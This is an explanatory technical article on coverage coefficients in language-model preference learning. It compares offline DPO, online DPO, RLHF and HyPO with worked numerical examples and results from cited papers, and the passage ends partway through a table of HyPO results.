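# Coverage coefficients and the limits of preference learning from a model's own samples

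## What does it mean to learn preferences from a model's own samples?

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the winner more likely. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Often both responses come from the model being trained. The judge then only has to recognise a good answer rather than write one, but can only compare responses the model already produces. Coverage coefficients measure how well a model's output distribution covers good responses, and theorists use them to bound the feedback and computation that this kind of training needs.

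The theory treats a language model as a policy, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over complete responses. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that policy π answers prompt x with response y. This probability is the product of many next-word probabilities, so it is tiny for a long response. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that preference training starts from.

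### One training step

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a training step with a prompt that asks for places to visit in Paris. The current model samples two responses from its own distribution. One recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to avoid Paris and go to the countryside. An annotator, which in their experiments is a larger language model given written instructions, compares the two. Annotators of this kind can favour a response because of its position, so Guo and colleagues present the pair in both orders and average the scores. If the Notre-Dame response is preferred, it becomes the winner y_w and the other becomes the loser y_l, and a gradient step changes the model's parameters so that y_w gains probability relative to y_l. The slightly changed model then samples a pair of responses to the next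 prompt.

In this loop, the model's parameters determine which responses are sampled and also enter the loss. Guo and colleagues differentiate only through the loss and treat the sampled pair as fixed data. The gradient therefore contains no term for how informative the next pair will be.

### From choices to a target policy

A single comparison carries very little information: one response won. To turn many such choices into a goal for training, most of the theory assumes that each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

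P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses of equal reward each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning and a gap of 2 gives it 88%, so a single label can favor the worse response. Real annotators are noisy too. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects.

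Only differences in reward matter in this formula. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that it does not change the best policy either. As *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out, the model does rule out intransitive preferences, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

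Training then aims at high reward without too large a departure from the reference policy. The KL-regularised objective expresses this as

J_β(π) = E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The positive number β sets the strength of this penalty, so a small β permits large changes. Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was learned from, and because the penalty preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues observe that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response,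 or on the few that tie for highest.

The objective has an exact maximiser:

π*_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts from the objective for one prompt, which is the average under π of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β times the KL divergence of π from π*_β, plus β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π = π*_β maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

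A toy case shows how much hangs on β. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with the rewards and starting probabilities below.

| Response | Reward | Starting model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 76.5% | 0.0002% |
| B | 1 | 9.9% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| C | 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.6% |

With β = 1, the optimal policy is much like the starting model. With β = 0.1, it puts nearly all its probability on a response that the starting model gives once in a thousand tries. Because the formula multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by a factor that depends on its reward, a response with probability zero under π_ref keeps probability zero whatever its reward.

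### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

We can't compute π*_β directly, because the rewards are unknown and Z(x) sums over too many texts to enumerate. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, a network that outputs a score r_φ(x, y). Training minimises −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then draws responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy to increase the KL-regularised objective. Song and colleagues call this online because it keeps generating new responses, although it collects no new preference labels once the reward model is trained. Guo and colleagues note that the scores become less trustworthy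 as the policy changes, because the reward model was trained on one distribution of responses and must now score another.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula for π*_β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

so the reward is, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a log-ratio of two policies. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The intractable β log Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown optimum gives the DPO loss for one pair:

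−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Computing the loss requires the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the trainable policy and the reference. No other response appears in the expression. The gradient raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight that is large when the current policy ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks the pair correctly.

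With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and the right assumptions, reinforcement learning and DPO lead to the same policy. But while DPO on a fixed dataset trains only on the labelled pairs, reinforcement learning also trains on samples outside them, using scores that may be wrong.

### Where the pairs come from

Offline learning collects the pairs once, before training. In the basic DPO recipe, the reference policy generates two responses per prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the model trains on this fixed set. Guo and colleagues attribute this practice to the cost and complexity of collecting human judgements, which make it impractical to have people label new responses while a model trains.

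Theorems for the offline setting often assume that π_ref wrote the pairs, but practice differs considerably. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for part of the DPO stage of the open model OLMo 3, a different and larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred responses and the very small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. When the model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses to bring π_ref closer to the data. The theory can also accommodate the mismatch, but the bound has to change. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) remark in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that their bound for offline learners then depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the data instead of the reference policy's coverage.

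On-policy learning draws new responses from the current model and obtains new labels on them as training proceeds. The standard example is online DPO, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* as a procedure in T rounds, starting from the policy π_ref. In each round a prompt arrives, the current policy draws two responses, an annotator labels them, the pair joins the dataset, and minimising the DPO loss on the whole dataset yields the next policy. Kim and colleagues analyse a variant that draws a large batch in each round and fits only that batch, while Guo and colleagues take one gradient step per batch. Every version keeps the original π_ref in the ratios inside the loss and changes only the policy that draws the responses.

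Developers now use the method at scale, with models as annotators. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes an annotator that outputs the probability that a response wins instead of simply picking a winner, so a 55% probability produces only a soft preference. Developers can also combine online and offline learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers trained their 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone. At 70 billion parameters, online DPO alone led to short, brittle responses, so they ran offline DPO first.

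Another option is to explore deliberately, by changing the objective or the sampler to favor responses whose comparison would be informative. Xie and colleagues call online DPO passive exploration because it samples whatever the current policy produces. Their algorithm adds a bonus term to the DPO loss and compares one response from the current policy with one from π_ref.

### What the bounds count

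One method can be more efficient than another in its use of preference labels, generated responses or gradient steps, and a comparison means little without specifying which. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count feedback queries separately from the responses the learner draws. They expect feedback to be the scarcer resource in many applications, since human judgement is expensive and formal proof checking can be slow. Their setting has numerical rewards, though they note that their main algorithms extend to preferences. In this setting, online DPO uses as many feedback queries as responses, because every response it draws gets a reward. An exploratory method can instead generate many candidates and request feedback on only a few.

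*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also works with numerical rewards. It counts gradient steps separately from samples because optimisation can stall even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise.

The counts differ widely in the Apertus run at 8 billion parameters. One pass covered 242,688 prompts. The model generated 12 responses to each, about 2.9 million in all, and a judge model scored every response for helpfulness. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair, and training used the 242,688 pairs in 948 gradient steps of 256 pairs each. The run therefore used 242,688 labels if one counts comparisons, or about 2.9 million if one counts judge scores. The label counts in standard analyses of online DPO do not transfer directly to this recipe, because those analyses assume two independent draws rather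 than the best and worst of 12.

A dataset can also contain more comparisons than responses. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses for each of 25,000 prompts and formed all six possible pairs for each prompt, which yielded 150,000 comparisons from 100,000 responses.

### Responses that never come up

Response C in the table above is the best of the three, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on it. The starting model produces it with probability 0.001. Twelve draws, the number used for Apertus, would include it about 1.2% of the time. Even a dataset of 500 pairs for this one prompt, or 1,000 draws, would miss it with probability 0.999^1000, which is about 37%.

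If C is never sampled, no annotator compares it with anything. The informative pairs all compare A with B. The DPO loss on those pairs depends on how probable B is relative to A, so it is the same whether the policy gives C a probability of one in a million or 99%. C's reward is also absent from a reward model's training loss, so any score the model gives C is an extrapolation. More labels on A and B improve the estimate of the gap between them but provide no information about C. Sampling again from the updated policy helps only if the update happened to make C more likely.

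Real language models share parameters across all texts, rather than storing a separate entry for each response as a table would. A step that favours B over A therefore also shifts the probability of C, in a direction that depends on which responses the network represents as similar. If C has more of whatever made B better than A, the step can correctly raise C's probability. Song and colleagues show that such generalisation can lead DPO to optimal responses absent from its data, and that without it DPO can raise the probability of responses worse than those in its data.

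## How is coverage measured?

The starting model in the last example almost never gives response C, but the optimal regularised policy at β = 0.1 nearly always does. A coverage coefficient measures this mismatch using the ratio of a response's probability under a target policy to its probability under the policy that draws the samples, usually π_ref. A large ratio means that training needs responses that sampling rarely produces. Theorists use several coefficients, which differ in the target policy and in whether they take the largest ratio or an average.

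They can be computed for a small example with the same three responses and starting probabilities as the earlier table, but with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the largest reward, R_max, is 1. With β = 0.1, the normaliser Z is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 148.4 + 0.001 × 22,026, or about 37.6.

| Response | Reward | π_ref | exp(reward/β) | π*_β | Ratio π*_β/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
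| B | 0.5 | 0.099 | 148.4 | 0.391 | 3.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.001 | 22,026 | 0.586 | 585.5 |

Halving the rewards has the same effect on π*_β as doubling β, which is why C gets 58.6% here and got 99.6% before.

### Covering one target policy

The single-policy coverage coefficient of π*_β is the largest ratio over all prompts and responses:

C(π*_β) = max over x, y of π*_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The coefficient is about 586 in the example. Foster and colleagues interpret it informally as the number of responses one must draw from π_ref to get a high reward by chance. Its smallest value is 1, reached only if π_ref already equals the target.

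This coefficient has an upper bound that depends only on the reward range and β. Dividing the formula for π*_β by π_ref gives exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from π_ref. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β), and Z(x) is at least 1 because it averages numbers that are all at least 1. The ratio therefore never exceeds exp(R_max/β). In the example, this bound is e^10, or about 22,000, which is larger than the actual coefficient by a factor of Z = 37.6.

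The ratio for a response is also at most 1/π_ref(y | x), because no probability exceeds 1. For C, this limit is 1,000. The exponential bound matters when the starting probability is far smaller than C's. Suppose π_ref gave the best response with probability 10^−50. At β = 0.1, the optimal regularised policy could raise that probability by a factor of at most 22,000. The coverage coefficient can therefore be moderate even when the optimal regularised policy almost never gives the best response.

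The averaged form replaces the maximum with an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the target π:

C_avg(π) = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) call this the L1 coverage coefficient in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They also use the term concentrability, the older name for this family of measures in offline reinforcement learning. For π*_β in the example, response C contributes 0.586 × 585.5, or about 343, and B contributes about 1.5, for a total of 344.

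The averaged coefficient cannot exceed the largest ratio, but it can be far smaller. If the target gives some response with probability 10^−6 and π_ref gives it with probability 10^−12, the ratio is a million, but the response adds only 1 to the average because the target hardly ever gives it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for softmax policies, which take normalised exponentials of scores, the largest ratio can be exponentially large while the average stays almost constant. The averaged coefficient minus one is, up to a constant factor, the chi-squared divergence between target and reference, so an algorithm that penalises this divergence directly limits the averaged coverage of its output.

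### Covering many policies

A learner does not know π*_β in advance, and errors in its estimates may lead it to another policy. Global coverage accounts for this by taking the largest ratio over every policy the learner could output. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) assumes that, for some constant C_glo, π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for all policies, responses and prompts that occur. If any policy is allowed, the largest ratio comes from the policy that always gives the rarest response, so C_glo = 1/0.001 = 1,000 in the example.

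In the same calculation for a language model, the rarest of n possible responses has probability at most 1/n, so global coverage over all policies is at least n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, n is about 10^470. Restricting the learner reduces this number. If it can output only policies proportional to π_ref · exp(f/β), where f is an estimated reward between 0 and R_max, the earlier argument caps the ratio for each of them at exp(R_max/β).

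Local coverage restricts the policies differently, taking the largest ratio over those whose KL divergence from π_ref, averaged over prompts, is at most some radius ε. In the example, moving probability to C from A and B in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref raises C's ratio the most for a given divergence. With a radius of 1, C's probability can reach about 22%, so local coverage is about 221. The policy π*_β has a divergence of 4.18, and at that radius local coverage is about 694. It reaches 1,000 at a radius of 6.9, which is large enough to include a policy that always gives C. In general, a radius of R_max/β always includes π*_β, because the optimum's KL penalty never exceeds the reward it gains.

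Local coverage never exceeds global coverage, since it considers fewer policies, but Song and colleagues caution that it can still be exponentially large. A policy with a small average divergence from π_ref can have enormous probability ratios on responses it rarely gives. For example, if a response has probability 10^−12 under π_ref, and a new policy gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like π_ref, the KL divergence is only about 0.22, while the ratio for that response is ten billion.

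Coverability drops the reference policy altogether. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for sequential decision problems, and Xie and colleagues later applied it to whole responses in their work on exploratory preference optimisation. For a class of policies Π, it is the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution μ would achieve:

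C_cov(Π) = min over μ of max over π in Π and y of π(y) / μ(y)

This formula is for a single prompt. The 2022 paper proves that its value equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives to each. If π(y) ≤ C · μ(y) for every policy and response, these highest probabilities sum to at most C, because μ sums to one. Choosing μ proportional to them makes the smallest valid C equal to their sum.

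If all policies are allowed, each of the three responses has probability 1 under some policy, so coverability is 3, which the uniform distribution achieves. A smaller class can have lower coverability. If Π contains only π_ref and π*_β, the highest probabilities sum to 0.9 + 0.391 + 0.586, or about 1.9. Coverability is low when the policies overlap a great deal, even if the starting model is poor. Low coverability means that a good sampling distribution exists, but the learner may not know how to produce it.

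### Covering the best responses, and covering features

Response coverage needs no target policy, only the set of responses with the highest reward. Writing Y*_x for that set, Huang and colleagues, in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as

C_resp = average over prompts of 1 / π_ref(Y*_x | x)

If a model gives an optimal response with probability p, it takes 1/p draws on average to produce one. C_resp is the average of this number over prompts. In the example it is 1/0.001 = 1,000.

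The coefficients so far treat every response as a separate item and ignore the generalisation that shared parameters allow. Kim and colleagues capture it in a simplified model, in which a fixed function φ(x, y) describes each prompt and response by a list of numbers called features. The policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)), and training adjusts only the weights θ. A comparison between two responses is informative about θ only in the direction in which their features differ. The useful quantity is therefore the feature covariance V(π), which records how much the features vary among the responses that π gives to the same prompt. The coefficient is the smallest C for which

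V(π*_β) ⪯ C · V(π_ref)

The symbol ⪯ means that in every direction of feature space, the variance under the target is at most C times the variance under the starting model.

In the example, the coefficient C depends heavily on the features. If each response has its own feature, the coefficient is about 245. If there is a single feature and it equals the reward, the variance is 0.0232 under π_ref and 0.0735 under π*_β, so the coefficient is only 3.2. It is lower because comparisons of A with B then also reveal the reward of response C. If response C did not fit the pattern, no number of these comparisons would expose the error. A low feature coefficient also does not make response C any easier to draw from π_ref.

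### How the coefficients compare

| Coefficient | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Coverability, all policies | 3 |
| Feature coverage, one feature equal to the reward | 3.2 |
| Feature coverage, one feature per response | 245 |
| Averaged coverage of π*_β | 344 |
| Single-policy coverage of π*_β | 586 |
| Local coverage, KL radius 4.18 | 694 |
| Global coverage, all policies | 1,000 |
| Response coverage | 1,000 |
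| Upper bound exp(R_max/β) | 22,026 |

Part of this order holds in general. For any problem,

averaged ≤ single-policy ≤ local ≤ global

provided that the KL radius is large enough to include π*_β and that the global class contains the policies within the radius. Feature coverage also never exceeds single-policy coverage, as Kim and colleagues observe. The variance under π*_β is no larger than the mean squared distance from any fixed point, including the mean under π_ref, and switching from π_ref to π*_β multiplies an average of squares by at most the largest ratio. Coverability never exceeds global coverage for the same class, since π_ref is one of the sampling distributions that μ could be.

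In other pairs of coefficients, either one can be larger. If the starting model were already optimal, single-policy coverage would be 1, while coverability over all policies would still be 3. On a single prompt, the single-policy coverage of π*_β is at most the response coverage, because Z(x) is at least π_ref(Y*_x | x) times exp(r/β), where r is the best reward. Across many prompts the inequality can reverse, because single-policy coverage takes the worst prompt and response coverage takes an average.

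### How many draws it takes

Best-of-N sampling gives these numbers a practical meaning. It draws N responses to a prompt from π_ref, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring, without any training. The guarantees below assume an exact numerical reward, which a proof checker might supply but a noisy pairwise comparison does not. Huang and colleagues show that with an imperfect reward model, drawing more responses can eventually make the result worse, because the selection depends increasingly on the reward model's errors.

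With an exact reward, best-of-N fails to return an optimal response only if none of the N draws is optimal. If each draw for a given prompt is optimal with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np) and therefore less than 1/(Np). The average of 1/p over prompts is the response coverage, C_resp, so the overall failure rate is at most C_resp/N. About C_resp/ε draws per prompt are enough to keep failures below a fraction ε of prompts.

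For the three-response example and a 5% failure rate, this rule gives 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 draws. The exact calculation gives far fewer. The chance of missing C in N draws is 0.999^N, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 draws. After 1,000 draws, the average waiting time, the chance of having found C is 63%.

The rule is more cautious because it uses only an average over prompts, and a harder mixture of prompts can have the same average. Suppose a model always answers 90% of prompts optimally and the other 10% only once in 10,000 tries. Its response coverage is again about 1,000. With 3,000 draws per prompt, it now fails to produce an optimal answer on 7.4% of all prompts, and reducing that to 5% takes about 6,900 draws. The number of draws needed on a single prompt grows only with log(1/ε), but the number needed to guarantee the result for every mixture with the same average grows with 1/ε.

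Single-policy coverage gives a different guarantee, which compares the expected reward of best-of-N with that of a target policy. Suppose each draw y from π_ref is accepted with probability π(y | x)/(C · π_ref(y | x)), where C is the target's largest ratio. Averaged over y, the acceptance probability is 1/C, and accepted draws have exactly the target's distribution. The chance that none of N draws is accepted is at most e^(−N/C). Best-of-N returns a response at least as good as any accepted draw, so its expected reward falls short of the target's by at most R_max · e^(−N/C). Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this form with an additional term for reward errors.

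In the example, 586 × log(20), or about 1,755 draws, are enough to guarantee an expected reward within 0.05 of the 0.78 that π*_β achieves. The actual expected reward is higher, at 0.91, because those draws include C with probability 83% and almost certainly include B. The coefficient is 586 instead of 1,000 because π*_β is an easier target to match, since it gives C only 58.6% of the time.

A target may also contain a few badly covered responses that hardly matter. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by replacing the single coefficient with a curve called the coverage profile. For each number M, the profile gives the fraction of the target's responses whose ratio is at least M. For π*_β in the example, it is 97.6% at M = 1, 58.6% for M between 4 and 585, and zero above that. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the profile at M is at most one half,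 best-of-N with 2M · log(1/ε) draws falls short of the target's reward by at most ε plus the profile's value at M. Responses with ratios of at least M therefore add no more to the shortfall than their probability under the target.

Chen and colleagues also prove a converse. For any model, target and N, there is a reward function on which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half the profile at 2N. They prove this by giving reward 1 to exactly the responses whose ratio is at least 2N. Poor coverage therefore makes best-of-N fall short on some reward functions, though best-of-N may still do well with an easier reward on the same responses.

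The profile can reveal more than a KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. In the example, none of the target's responses have a ratio of 1,000 or more, but applying a general inequality from the same paper to the divergence of 4.18 shows only that at most 71% do. Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained transformers to find paths through graphs. The KL divergence between the training data and the model fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage also predicted best-of-N success better than the divergence did.

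### What one number can hide

Two models with the same coefficient may differ on individual prompts. Suppose one prompt in a million has an optimal response with starting probability 10^−9. For a policy that always answers optimally, the worst-case coefficient is then at least a billion, while that prompt adds only 1,000 to response coverage. If the starting probability were zero, both would be infinite, even though best-of-N could still succeed on all the other prompts. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their best-of-N analysis by defining coverage separately for each prompt.

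Most answers can be phrased in more than one way, which also complicates measuring coverage. If C is replaced with 100 paraphrases, each with reward 1 and starting probability 0.00001, response coverage stays at 1,000 because it adds up the probability of all optimal responses. The single-policy coverage of π*_β also stays at 586. But global coverage over all policies rises to 100,000, and coverability rises to 102. A target policy that always produces one particular paraphrase also has a coverage coefficient of 100,000, even though its reward is no higher than that of a policy using all 100.

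Responses that are almost as good have the opposite effect. If B had a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.5, response coverage would still be 1,000 because C would still be the only optimal response. The single-policy coverage of π*_β would fall from 586 to about 11 because that policy would produce B 99% of the time. The smaller number is more useful if a reward of 0.99 is good enough.

Finally, the coverage of π*_β depends on β, as the original three responses show.

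| β | Probability of C under π*_β | Single-policy coverage | Averaged coverage | exp(R_max/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 2.6 | 1.04 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 6.6% | 66 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 58.6% | 586 | 344 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 996 | 991 | 485 million |

The starting model is the same in every row. Its coverage looks excellent at β = 1 only because the penalty keeps the target close to the starting model. As β falls towards zero, π*_β converges to the policy that maximises reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* for the same formula with a reward computed from the model itself. The coverage coefficient of π*_β then levels off at 1,000, the inverse of C's starting probability, while the exponential bound grows without limit.

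## Why can offline training fail when the best policy is covered?

If the coverage coefficient of π*_β is close to 1, the starting model already produces the responses that training should favour, and even a modest dataset will contain many comparisons between them. Offline training can still produce a bad policy, because the DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, and policies that assign the same probabilities to those responses can differ completely on the rest.

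Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. π_ref gives A and B with probability just under 0.5 each, and C with probability one in a million. A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and β = 1. The optimal regularised policy gives A about 73% of the time and B about 27%, so its coverage coefficient is only 1.46. A dataset of 10,000 pairs drawn from π_ref has a 98% chance of containing no C.

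On such a dataset, the policy affects the DPO loss only through the gap

β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

At the optimum this gap is 1, the true difference in reward. Another policy could give C 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% between A and B in the same proportion as before. Its probabilities for A and B are both 100 times smaller, so the gap is still 1 and the DPO loss is exactly the same.

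| | Optimal policy | Policy that favours C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 73.1% | 0.731% |
| Probability of B | 26.9% | 0.269% |
| Probability of C | 0.00005% | 99% |
| Gap in the DPO loss | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| KL divergence from π_ref | 0.11 | 13.6 |
| KL-regularised objective | 0.62 | −13.6 |

The KL divergence distinguishes the two policies. Almost all of the 13.6 comes from C, which contributes 0.99 × log(0.99/10^−6), or about 13.7. Even if C had a reward of 1, the objective would be −12.6, so the policy that favours C is a bad solution whether or not C is a good response. DPO is derived from an objective with this penalty, but its loss evaluates the log-ratios only on the dataset's responses.

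The example shows what the loss permits, but where training ends up also depends on the model and the optimiser. If each response had its own score, plain gradient descent from π_ref would never change C's score, and C would stay rare. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so updates on A and B can also change C's score.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues use this weakness to show a general separation between DPO and RLHF. They assume that the response pairs are sampled from π_ref, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true rewards are bounded. They also assume that each method's learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε over responses drawn from π_ref. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's log-ratio to π_ref.

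The average error over π_ref can be small even when the errors on rare responses are very large. The policy that favours C implies that C's reward is 19 higher than B's, when their true rewards are equal. But the mean squared error in the reward gap, over pairs drawn from π_ref, is about 0.0007, because so few pairs contain C.

For DPO, the positive result requires global coverage with constant C_glo:

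J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_DPO) ≤ O(C_glo · √ε)

Without global coverage, some policy satisfies the same accuracy condition but has an objective of minus infinity. For RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′. Local coverage is then enough, with C_loc the coefficient for policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from π_ref:

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_RLHF) ≤ O(C_loc · √ε)

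Both upper bounds start from the same observation. Each method returns the policy π̂ that maximises the KL-regularised objective for its own learned reward r̂. Under that reward, π̂ does at least as well as π*_β. Replacing r̂ by the true reward r changes the objective only through the reward errors, since the KL terms cancel. This gives

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π*(r − r̂) − E_π̂(r − r̂)

The average reward error therefore matters under both the optimal policy and the learned one. Training limits this error only under π_ref, and the limit for another policy is looser by a factor that depends on that policy's largest probability ratio to π_ref. In the example, this ratio is 1.46 for the optimal policy and 990,000 for the policy that favours C. Covering the optimal policy limits the average error under that policy, but not under the learned one.

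For the negative result, Song and colleagues use three responses, the third of which has probability zero under π_ref. They start from the optimal policy and lower the implied reward of the first two responses by √ε each. The mean squared error is then exactly ε, and the probabilities of those two responses are multiplied by e^(−√ε/β). The remaining probability must go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response receives 63% of the probability.

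Strictly, this result applies only to responses that π_ref can never produce, and a language model gives every text a positive probability. C_glo is then finite, but for arbitrary policies it is so large (at least 10^470 in the earlier calculation) that the upper bound for DPO is still useless in practice.

RLHF avoids this problem because the reward model's scores are bounded, which keeps the trained policy near π_ref. As with π*_β, the KL penalty never exceeds the policy's gain in reward over π_ref, measured here by the reward model. That gain is at most 2R′, so the KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β.

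Song and colleagues acknowledge that without the bound R′ on its outputs, a reward model could fail in the same way as DPO. They consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, while the log-ratio of two policies has no natural limit. In the example, a reward model with outputs between 0 and 1 can multiply C's probability by at most e, however inaccurate its score for C.

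Local coverage gives a weaker guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL radius is 1. A policy that gives C 9.5% of the time falls within this radius, so C_loc is about 95,000. A small β also weakens the protection. For C to become as likely as A, the reward model must score C 13.1 higher than A at β = 1, but only 0.66 higher at β = 0.05.

Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty needs more than coverage of the optimal policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this coverage can be enough for pessimistic methods, though Song and colleagues consider its algorithm computationally intractable.

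### What the fresh samples are for

RLHF is "online" in this comparison only because it keeps sampling from the current policy. It collects no new preference labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, nevertheless attributes the separation to exploration, in which online methods discover high-reward responses that the data did not cover. The proof by Song and colleagues does not include any such discovery. If no labelled pair contains C, sampling C again only repeats the reward model's extrapolated score.

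Fresh samples can be used to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty needs no labels, because π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x) can be computed for any sampled response. If C's probability has risen to 10%, about one sample in ten is a C, with a log-ratio of 11.5. A penalty computed only on responses in the dataset would miss that term.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling cannot create new information about human preferences, because the reward model that scores the new samples was trained on the original comparisons. The paper also proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under exact optimisation, whatever the coverage, if the reward models and the policies can represent the same reward functions. This does not contradict the separation, because bounding the reward model's outputs excludes rewards that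 a DPO policy can still imply.

### Adding the missing penalty to DPO

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, adds the penalty to DPO directly. It minimises

DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each HyPO training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs from the dataset and the KL term on unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy. HyPO needs no reward model. In the example, any positive λ breaks the tie between the two policies in favour of the one that rarely gives C. If the algorithm enforced a KL limit of 2R′/β exactly, it would have the same kind of local-coverage guarantee as RLHF. Since R′ is unknown in practice, Song and colleagues tune λ instead.

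Some other methods penalise KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is easier to compute because it needs only stored samples from π_ref. It would also penalise the policy that gives C 99% of the time, since A and B become so rare. For a smaller shift, though, it increases much less than KL(π ‖ π_ref) does. If C's probability rises to 10% and A and B keep their proportions, KL(π_ref ‖ π) increases only from 0.12 to 0.23, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) increases from 0.11 to 1.16.

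Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a standard dataset for summarising Reddit posts. They used two open Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on human-written summaries, they trained it for one pass over about 93,000 preference pairs, with λ = 0.0001 for HyPO. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 validation posts. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

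| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
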